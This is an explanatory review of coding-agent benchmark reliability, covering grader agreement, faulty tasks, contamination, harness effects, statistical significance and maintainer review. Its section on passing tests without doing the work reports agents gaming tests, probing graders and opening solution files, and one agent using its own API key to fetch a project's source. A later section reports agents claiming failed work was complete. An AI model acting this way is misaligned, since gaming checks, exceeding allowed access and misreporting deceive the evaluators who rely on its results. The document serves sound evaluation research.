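### AI graders compared with people

Tran and colleagues compared AI and human graders on 18 applications that three models had built from six Vibe Code Bench descriptions. The scripts for these applications contained 1,401 steps. Two reviewers from a group of three worked through each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it, and marked every step as passed or failed. Four AI graders marked the same applications.

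| Grader | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% of steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |
| Another human reviewer | 88.6% to 93.6%, depending on the pair |

Three of the AI graders did almost as well as people. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers less often than a coin toss would (about half the time), so random errors can't explain its result. Its agreement would be this low if it failed nearly every step and the reviewers passed about two thirds of them. It may have stopped early on many workflows, since it cost $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 also tied for third place at building applications in the main results, so a model that builds applications well may still be a poor grader. Tran and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.5 because it agreed best with people, and cost didn't affect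 their choice. Choosing GPT-5.2 to save money would have produced very different scores.

Even 86% agreement overstates how reliable the graders are, because graders sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each passed a random 70% of the steps, they would agree on about 58% of them. The human reviewers, like the AI graders, saw only the pages, so they would miss the same hidden permission faults.

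The agreement figure doesn't show whether the grader's errors lower scores, by failing working steps, or raise them, by passing broken ones, either. Wrongly failed steps matter more under Vals AI's new rule that every step must succeed. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of working steps at random, a flawless ten-step workflow would pass only about 60% of the time. The second model that Vals AI added in November 2026 should catch many of these wrongly failed steps. But it reviews only failed steps, so a broken step that the grader passes by mistake still counts as a success.

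### Repeated builds and repeated grading

A model given the same description twice builds two different applications. Tran and colleagues separated this variation from the grader's inconsistency, using six descriptions and the same three models. In one experiment, each model built every application five times and the grader marked each build once. In the other, the grader marked a single build of each application five times. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much an average typically varies by chance.

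| Model that built the applications | Five builds, each graded once | One build, graded five times | Variance due to building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 | 73.5% |

Most of the variation in scores comes from building, so having each model build again improves a benchmark more than grading the same builds again. A score from a single build can be misleading. The Gemini builds chosen for repeated grading scored 37.6%, almost twice the average of Gemini's five builds from the same descriptions.

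Low variation in grading shows only that the grader is consistent. A grader that always misses the same faint error message will give the same wrong mark every time it grades the same app.

Scores on small tasks in existing applications also vary from run to run. Ruby on Rails reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs, three percentage points more than in the official run.

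### Checking a grader on applications nobody has seen

When an agent adds a feature to an existing application, the evaluator can test the grader on known examples. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026) explains how the Rails Foundation's benchmark does this. Each task includes one change that plants a bug or removes a feature, and another that solves the task. The tests should fail on the damaged application and pass on the repaired one.

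Grading is harder when the agent builds the application from scratch, a problem Dementyev and Turner (2026) discuss in an earlier part of *The Agents on Rails Files*. They work at Evil Martians, the software consultancy that built the benchmark for the foundation. In the benchmark's third stage, released in October 2026, some agents build complete applications from product descriptions. Nobody can write ordinary Rails tests for these pages in advance, because two good agents may label the buttons and order the steps differently. The grader therefore has to test the application from outside.

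The techniques they discuss include interface contracts and mutation testing. An interface contract is a set of details that the instruction specifies so that the grader can locate the pages and controls it tests. For the clinic, it might require a calendar page at /calendar and a button labelled "Reschedule", and leave everything else to the agent. Like ABC-Bench's detailed instructions, such a contract does some of the design work for the agent.

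ABC-Bench lacked a stricter procedure called mutation testing, in which an evaluator plants a fault in a working application, such as a missing permission check, and confirms that the grader reports it. The evaluator also needs to test whether the grader rejects good designs, for example by restoring the check, moving a button into a menu, and confirming that the application still passes. After a few dozen such changes, the evaluator can estimate how often the grader makes each kind of error. These estimates cover only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

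### Faulty tasks in public benchmarks

A grader can follow its instructions exactly and still give the wrong mark if the task is faulty. The largest recent audit is OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes that developers made to real projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these tasks, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

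The faults fall into four main groups. The examples here apply them to the clinic.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests look for a table called audit_log, but the instruction doesn't name the table |
| Underspecified prompt | A hidden test requires a reason for every change, which the instruction never mentions |
| Low-coverage tests | No test checks that the record contains the old time |
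| Misleading prompt | The instruction asks for code 403, but the test expects 404 |

Low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incomplete work pass, while the other faults mostly lower scores. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the agent-assisted review found.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks, so these faults don't strictly cap the score. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound tasks can score at most 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of those passes. Others may come from lucky guesses at a hidden requirement or from memory of the published solution.

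OpenAI sells models that this benchmark ranks, so it has a motive to blame the tasks for failures. But the engineers judged more tasks broken than OpenAI's own process did. The estimate may even be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only the tasks the filter flagged.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has since withdrawn that advice. According to *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), the earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in nearly 60% of the unsolved tasks. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that are impossible to solve end up among the unsolved ones.

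OpenAI attributes many faults to the origin of the tasks. Developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. Most web-application benchmarks avoid this problem because their descriptions and tests were written for the benchmark, but their tasks can still be faulty. Vals AI was still repairing ambiguous and impossible steps in Vibe Code Bench a year after releasing it.

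### Contamination and unpublished tasks

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or their solutions. A high score may then reflect memory as well as skill. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from popular open-source projects. They showed models each task's number and small parts of the bug report, but none of the project's code. Human experts then checked whether the answers contained details that weren't in the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of contamination. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests.

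Chen and colleagues also measured how much this familiarity helps. They disguised each project by renaming its files, classes and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting some of it without changing its behavior. They also reworded the bug reports. Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks. A fourth, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, lost 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the bug reports made little difference. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, then submitted the same repair.

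The disguise might lower scores simply by making the code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the sample is small. The disguise had cut the model's score on older tasks by about a quarter. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, and random variation could offset a difference that small.

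Writing new tasks and keeping them private prevents a model from memorising the solutions in training. DeepSWE, for example, uses 113 newly written problems with new tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

A model trained on hundreds of public booking systems has a head start on building a clinic's booking application, even if the task description has never been published. This is not necessarily a problem if the score is used only for claims about similar applications, since a human engineer's experience with them is also part of that engineer's skill. But the score gives little evidence about how well the model would handle unusual software.

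Private tasks also become less private as they are used. Testing a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to that developer. Tran and colleagues published the applications that models built for their study, along with the logs, and later models could train on that material. Outsiders also can't easily find faults in tasks they can't see. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro so thoroughly because its tasks were public.

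### Passing the tests without doing the work

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the database no longer stored data. It still passed its tests because the test data followed a predictable pattern, which let the program calculate each expected answer when the test requested it.

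*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) contains 20 tasks that require an agent to move a whole project to another technology without changing its behaviour. Some involve web software, such as moving a browser interface from Vue to React. Behavioural tests are especially easy to pass without doing this kind of work, because the old version already behaves correctly. An agent that copies the old code, or changes nothing, passes them all.

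Hong and colleagues therefore added two checks. A language model reads the old and new code and decides whether the migration really happened. If the work also passes every fixed test, six AI agents each spend up to an hour looking for any difference in behaviour. They can reject it only by supplying a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Eight models produced 520 attempts.

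| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Not a real migration, and some fixed tests failed | 150 |
| Not a real migration, but every fixed test passed | 30 |
| Real migration, but some fixed tests failed | 252 |
| Real migration and every fixed test passed, but the six agents found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three checks | 28 |

The fixed tests alone would have counted 118 successes, about four times the final number. A quarter of those 118 weren't real migrations.

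Five of the 30 false migrations were line-by-line translations of a C program into Rust, not copies. The judge rejected them because they kept the original's manual memory management and the risks that moving to Rust was supposed to remove. A team that only wanted to stop using C might have accepted them. The 60 later rejections also reflect a strict standard. In one, a web server handled an upload differently if the request had an extra space in a particular header. Most users would never notice, but a program that sends such requests would break.

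Hong and colleagues also checked the judge. Two software-engineering researchers assessed 156 attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their assessments matched the judge's on 140 (89.7%). In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the judge was too strict. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, but it passed a smaller share of attempts by GPT models than of attempts by other models.

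*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents try to cheat on very long tasks. Its 20 tasks include building copies of the work-chat application Slack and of Stripe's payment API. In 13.8% of 1,300 attempts, the agent did something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to get around the tests. This second rate ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

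None of the 132 submissions with a known exploit earned credit. Desai and colleagues had designed the tasks to resist cheating, and had an AI agent search each task for exploits before they accepted it. But an exploit that got past both the grader and the later audit would be counted as an honest success, so this result covers only the exploits they found.

In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov ran the Rails benchmark, giving agents 20 feature requests for a web application called Fizzy. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 37% at its highest reasoning effort, which would have put it in second place. But it had found the key that connected it to its own model, used that key to call another model with web search, and downloaded Fizzy's source code from GitHub. After Kryukov and Petrov blocked this route, it scored 17%. The tests were hidden and 37% looked like an ordinary score, so the only way to find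 the problem was to check what the agent had done.

### The harness and its settings

Gorinova and colleagues compiled a table in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, depending on which of nine harnesses it used. The lowest and highest scores each have a margin of error of less than three points, so chance is not a plausible cause of the gap. The lowest came from Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer, so a developer's own harness doesn't necessarily get the highest score from its model on a given test.

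A harness also changes how a model behaves. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 typically used 4.8 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt in OpenAI's Codex and 0.4 million in an open-source harness called Terminus 2. In a sample of failed attempts that Desai and colleagues examined, cheating was the main cause of 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2, although the Terminus 2 figure is based on only 42 failures.

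Settings affect scores even when the harness stays the same. Kryukov and Petrov ran the Fizzy requests at each model's default reasoning effort and again at a higher one.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna scores above Gemini 3.8 Flash at higher effort, although its score at default effort makes it look useless for this work. The percentages are consistent with 60 attempts per model, so Luna's rise would be 16 more successful attempts, which is almost certainly not chance. Gemini's fall would be only three attempts and may be chance.

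Giving every model the same harness, as Vibe Code Bench does, makes the comparison fairer, but that harness may suit some models better than others. A company choosing an agent learns most from results obtained with the harness it plans to use and at a reasoning effort it can afford.

### Which differences between scores are large enough to trust

Tran and colleagues calculate the standard error of a score as s/√n, where n is the number of applications and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the applications' individual scores vary. In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 61.8% over 50 applications. Its standard deviation was 33.3 points, because some applications passed nearly everything and others passed almost nothing. The standard error was 33.3/√50, or 4.7 points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the model's true average over similar applications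 could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 71%.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, it is √(4.71² + 4.37²), or about 6.4 points. The table shows the same calculation for three other models.

| GPT-5.3-Codex compared with | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
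|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 23.9 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.7 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

By the usual standard, a gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 13 points here. GPT-5.3-Codex's leads over GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro are well above that threshold. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is below it, so that lead is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex is better.

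This calculation is too cautious because it treats the two sets of applications as unrelated. Both models built the same 50, and an application that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models application by application removes much of the variation caused by this shared difficulty. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the standard error of the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 would fall to about 4.5 points, and a gap of nine points would be statistically significant. The lead over Sonnet 4.6 would then be significant, but the 4.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 still wouldn't be. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 225 applications.

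The same reasoning applies to the leaderboard of December 3, 2026, where Claude Fable 5.2 in first place led GPT-6.2 Sol in fourth by four points. Assuming the leaderboard still averages scores over 50 applications and the correlation is again 0.5, that gap would reach two standard errors only if the standard deviation had fallen to about 14 points, less than half its value in March. The standard deviation has probably fallen, since scores bunch together near the maximum, but a fall that large seems unlikely.

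A standard error measures only random variation, not the bias from a grader that consistently misreads one kind of page, a harness that suits one developer's models, or training data that contained the tasks. Testing on more applications wouldn't remove these biases. Even a 20-point gap means little if the two scores come from different harnesses or benchmark versions.

The clinic's owner could reasonably ignore the four-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol on the December leaderboard and compare their prices instead, since Fable 5.2 cost nearly seven times as much per application.

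## Benchmark tasks compared with engineers' daily work

Even a perfectly graded benchmark measures only how well an agent does its tasks. Whether the score reflects engineering skill depends on how much of engineers' work those tasks cover and on what ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### What nine benchmarks claim to measure

In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks that appear in the developers' reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They looked in each benchmark's original paper or announcement for the ability it was meant to measure. They found this stated only for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, and inferred it for six others from the task descriptions. They left out FrontierSWE because its announcement contained too little information.

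| Benchmark | Ability | Stated or inferred | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering | Inferred | Pass rate, rubric pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development | Inferred | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding | Inferred | Pass rate, rubric score |
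| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development | Inferred | Share of workflows that pass |

Six of these eight benchmarks use a single measure. Three of the six (DeepSWE, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro) use one pass rate to represent an ability as broad as software engineering or software development. SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode also use a language model to grade the work against rubrics, lists of criteria such as whether a change stays within its scope.

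The inferred labels are one researcher's interpretation, made with help from a language model. SWE-bench Pro's label comes from a sentence in its paper about capturing "real-world software development", and a stricter reader might have labelled it "resolving issues in existing projects". Berndt and colleagues stress that they found threats to validity and did not prove any benchmark invalid. They did not systematically check what evidence of validity the benchmarks' builders had collected. They add that research on human programmers has similar problems. One study measured productivity as the share of acceptance tests that a programmer's code passed after two hours, which also needs evidence that it reflects productivity.

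### Labels for database and authorization tasks

SWE-bench Pro labels its tasks by the knowledge they require, such as databases or authentication and authorization, so an analyst could calculate a separate success rate for each area. If an agent solved 80% of all tasks but only 60% of those that involve authorization, a clinic's owner would have reason to check the permission rules in the agent's code carefully. The labels could also provide evidence of convergent validity if agents that do well on the authorization tasks also do well on tests such as SusVibes, which measure secure coding in a different way.

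Such an analysis would have limits. A label shows that a task requires knowledge of permissions, but the hidden tests may never attempt a forbidden action. The groups would also be small. If 80 of the 731 public tasks carried the authorization label, a score of 80% on them would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Authorization tasks might also be harder simply because they require larger changes. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) addresses this kind of question by relating agents' success on 51,000 tasks to properties of the required change, the project and the issue description.

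Labeling tasks by type and scope can show how much two similar benchmarks differ. According to *One to More, More to One* (2026), 87.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes and 86.2% require changes to only one file. In SWE-bench Pro, 47.3% are bug fixes and 59.2% require changes across several modules.

### What engineers ask agents to do

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in JetBrains code editors for everyday work. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) were the most common, but together they made up less than half of the messages. The same classifier put 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks into these two types.

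In the other messages, users asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work, run commands or refactor (restructure code without changing what it does). In sessions with at least three messages, 6.1% of messages asked how the project's own code worked and 9.7% asked general programming questions. Users also switched between types within a session, often following a feature request with a question about existing behaviour, some planning and a request for a review. The clinic's developer might ask for the receptionist role, then ask why bookkeepers can see the calendar, then have the agent review the new permission rule.

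These percentages are approximate. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, each pair agreed on about 76% of the labels on average, and nobody checked the labels against human ones. The classifier also counted 39.1% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks as bug fixes, eight percentage points fewer than *One to More, More to One* did. The data covers only work that engineers delegate to an agent, so it leaves out meetings, conversations with clients and code that engineers write themselves.

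The study also partly supports existing benchmarks. About half of the sessions (50.9%) had only one user message, the same format as a benchmark that gives the agent a single request. Some benchmarks also include work other than features and bug fixes. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks.

Slinko and colleagues classified the requests in three public collections of agent sessions and found a different mix in each, with requests to run commands dominating one of them. They conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everybody, and that benchmark builders should name their intended users and measure what those users ask for.

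### Split requests and missing information

Slinko and colleagues also tested whether splitting a request into several messages affects success. They divided each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages, sent one after another, and ran four models three times in each format. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but the changes were similar in size to the normal variation between runs. A single-request score may therefore be a fair guide to success in a longer session, although it understates the cost. However, the three messages together contained every requirement in the original request, so the study didn't test how agents deal with missing information.

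Coding agents do seem to perform worse when requests leave out information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions. In 88% of them, the user described only the problem or requested feature, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link or a date. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised success rates by about eight percentage points. Casual wording had only small effects.

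The seven models did not include the strongest ones, which may be better at working out what a user wants. The hidden tests still required the behaviour described in the original task, so the models may have lost some points for sensible guesses that differed from it.

Newer benchmarks are designed to reproduce more of a real session. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a simulated user can redirect the agent or add a requirement while it works. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a way to turn records of real sessions into tasks, with hidden tests and a rubric for engineering quality.

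### Tests based on one reference solution

In June 2026, Gorinova and colleagues argued that many coding benchmarks reward similarity to a single reference solution. SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the developers' original change, so the tests may depend on the functions those developers wrote. For the clinic, a test might call a function named move_appointment and fail an agent that built the same feature but gave the function another name. Gorinova and colleagues also object that the tests check only local behaviour. An agent can pass them all while duplicating code or ignoring the project's conventions.

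Most of the figures they cite in this part of their argument concern other faults, such as weak tests and solutions that leaked into the issue text. But there is direct evidence that tests reject good alternatives. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that in 2024, reviewers for OpenAI flagged 61.1% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

As one remedy, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the names of the classes and functions that the tests will use, and sometimes the names of API routes. Gorinova and colleagues accept a reference solution as a fair standard when the task is this specific. However, the agent then makes fewer design decisions, as it does with ABC-Bench's detailed instructions.

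Browser-graded suites such as Vibe Code Bench and ViBench largely avoid the problem, because the grader never calls the functions behind the page. A test script can still be unfair if it depends on a particular order of screens. The objection about design applies fully to these suites, because a browser agent never inspects the code.

Gorinova and colleagues prefer tests that accept many solutions. For the clinic, a program could generate thousands of bookings and check that no doctor ever has two appointments at once. They also want graders to check whether new code follows design rules, such as reusing existing functions. Their examples of good practice include methods from the blog of their employer, Tessl, so the company could benefit if benchmarks adopted these remedies. Overly strict tests are a well-established problem even without their evidence, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench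 Pro also found them.

### Code quality as an agent extends its own work

Poor design often causes trouble only when somebody has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an agent write a small program and then extend it several times, with 196 stages across 36 problems. At each stage, the agent receives its own earlier code and a description of what the program should now do, but no record of the earlier conversation. Hidden tests cover the new requirements and all the earlier ones.

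GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. No model completed a whole problem. In November 2026, Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, listed GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, only three more stages than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13.3%.

Scores on most other coding benchmarks rose quickly over the same period. Agents may have improved little at extending their own code, but the strict scoring may also hide progress. A stage fails if any test fails, and the agent has to infer many unusual cases missing from the description. On the core tests, which cover only behavior stated or shown in the description, Opus 5.5 passed 74.0% of stages and GPT-5.5 passed 66.8%. No model has yet completed a single problem, so some hidden tests may also be unfair.

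Orlanski and colleagues also measure the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the weight of all functions with more than ten paths divided by the total weight of all functions. Suppose the clinic's server has one rescheduling function with 16 paths and four other functions with two paths each, and every function is 25 lines long. The rescheduling function weighs 16 × √25 = 80 and the others weigh 10 each, so erosion is 80/120, or 0.67.

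That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average in 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34. The agents' code was also more verbose, at 0.44 compared with 0.19. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the open-source projects. The agents' code eroded about five times as much per stage as the projects did between sampled versions. This comparison is weak, because a stage adds a whole feature, while the change between two versions of an established project may be tiny.

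It is also unclear how much the erosion matters. It had almost no correlation with success at the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). Agents' code becomes more tangled, but these results don't show that this caused later failures. Tangled code could still slow down a human reader, which the study didn't test.

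When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by 34–58%. Quality still generally declined from stage to stage, and two of the three models passed fewer stages. On the November leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16 at its highest reasoning effort, slightly below the average for the open-source projects. Snorkel AI lists more patterns of wasteful code than the paper used, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

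In seven of the 36 problems, which account for 40 of the 196 stages, the agent builds a server that answers HTTP requests. One is a text-sharing service with logins and cookies, and another lets users search uploaded tables and later adds access control. In an eighth problem, the agent writes a tool for migrating SQLite databases, including filling in old rows and undoing changes. Writing this tool is a different skill from migrating a live database safely. Most of the remaining problems involve writing command-line programs.

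### Success over dependent steps

Zeng and colleagues use much larger requests in Multi-step SWE. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, and the agent has two to four hours for each one. A step might be to upgrade an application to the next version of its framework. As in SlopCodeBench, the agent continues from its own earlier code, and most steps also retest what earlier steps achieved.

The researchers ran nine models in November 2026, with four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing only 18.5% of the tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Long sequences don't always produce such low scores. The best model on ViBench 2.0 delivered a working product in 65% of builds after about 14 requests each. Scores also depend on the kind of work and the strictness of the tests.

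Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Early mistakes may cause later ones, but some tasks are also harder throughout. Separating the two effects would require giving agents a correct version of the earlier code at each step, which Zeng and colleagues plan to do.

Lack of time explains few failures, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Of all steps with such a report, 57% had failed, though the figure for Opus 5.5 was 26%. Agents often stopped once their code passed the public tests or tests they had written themselves. An agent's own tests can repeat the misunderstanding in its code.

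In a failure typical of maintenance work on web software, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a Java library during a migration without being asked, and the new version changed how the application handled two HTTP requests. Another agent made the same upgrade but compared the application with the original, noticed the difference and reversed it. A careful engineer would make that comparison, but a benchmark that only covers new applications can't test for it because there is no original.

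Four of the 69 tasks modernise an existing web application: a Rails application, a React dashboard, a Java server for Git repositories, and a PHP application that moves from MySQL to PostgreSQL. For the Rails application, the grader replays recorded requests and emails to check that the behaviour hasn't changed, apart from documented differences between versions. A few other tasks involve servers with web APIs, such as one for exchanging health records, but the agent has to write that server in C, which few web developers would choose. Most of the benchmark covers other software, including databases, video encoders and cryptography. Its overall score is therefore better evidence about long engineering projects in general than about web development.

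### A narrow test with a narrow claim

A narrow benchmark can still be a good one, just as a blood-sugar test is a good test for diabetes even though it doesn't measure eyesight. A benchmark of new web applications doesn't have to include code review or ten-year-old systems if people use its score only for claims about building new web applications. Berndt and colleagues recommend reading scores this way.

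A low score on a narrow test, such as one of permission rules, shows where the problem is, while an average over bug fixes, reviews and database migrations can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A team could choose several narrow tests that match its own work, much as Slinko and colleagues propose.

A benchmark that claims to measure only a narrow ability still has to measure it accurately. An application that shows patients one another's records isn't a working booking system, so a benchmark that misses this fault overstates even the narrow ability. Other people who use the score also have to keep the claim narrow. Model developers often list results from very different benchmarks under a general heading such as "coding", and readers can easily take each one as a sign of overall skill.

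A high score on Vibe Code Bench is useful evidence for the clinic's owner in choosing an agent to build the first version of the application. If the agent will also change the application for the next ten years, more relevant evidence comes from SlopCodeBench, Multi-step SWE, and maintainers' reviews of agents' changes to real projects.

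## Scores compared with reviewers, private code and production results

Checking whether benchmark scores predict real engineering skill requires judgements and outcomes from outside the benchmark. A few studies compare automatic scores with such evidence, but most of them involve software other than web applications.

### Maintainers' verdicts on changes that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers, developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed the solutions as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept or send back with comments. The maintainers came from three Python projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). METR didn't tell them whether a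 person or an AI had written each change.

Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the other 31 so that METR could check whether the tests rejected good work. The tests did so on one of 27 issues.

Maintainers' decisions also vary, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

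After this adjustment, the maintainers' score averaged 24.2 points below the automatic score across five models. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' solutions passed the tests, while the maintainers accepted about 23% of all solutions, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The 95% range for the 68% figure is about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so the maintainers were stricter than the tests either way. They may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger.

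The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- Poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards.
- Damage to other parts of the project.
- Failure to solve the reported problem.

Better tests could have caught the last two kinds of failure, but finding the first usually requires someone to read the code. Many more of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that maintainers accepted barely rose, because most of the newly passing changes still had poor code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on quality. An agent's test score and its acceptance rate can therefore rise at different times.

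Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. If the clinic's developer wrote "use the existing permission check instead of a new one", an agent might fix the change in a minute. METR also expects that better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. However, the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

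The changes were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. An earlier study, METR (2025), used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and METR's staff reviewed an agent's work themselves. The agent often wrote working code that wasn't ready to merge because it lacked tests or had problems with formatting or general quality.

None of the three projects in the 2026 study is a web application, so its results apply only indirectly to web-application benchmarks. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. An agent that grades an application through a browser never reads the code, so it would miss poor code quality at least as often as SWE-bench's tests do. But a newly built application has no established conventions for a coding agent to ignore, so the gap on these benchmarks could be smaller or larger than 24 points.

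### Ten tasks from private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test that uses companies' private code, so models can't have learned the solutions from the public internet. The tasks come from production systems that Specific Labs licensed, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

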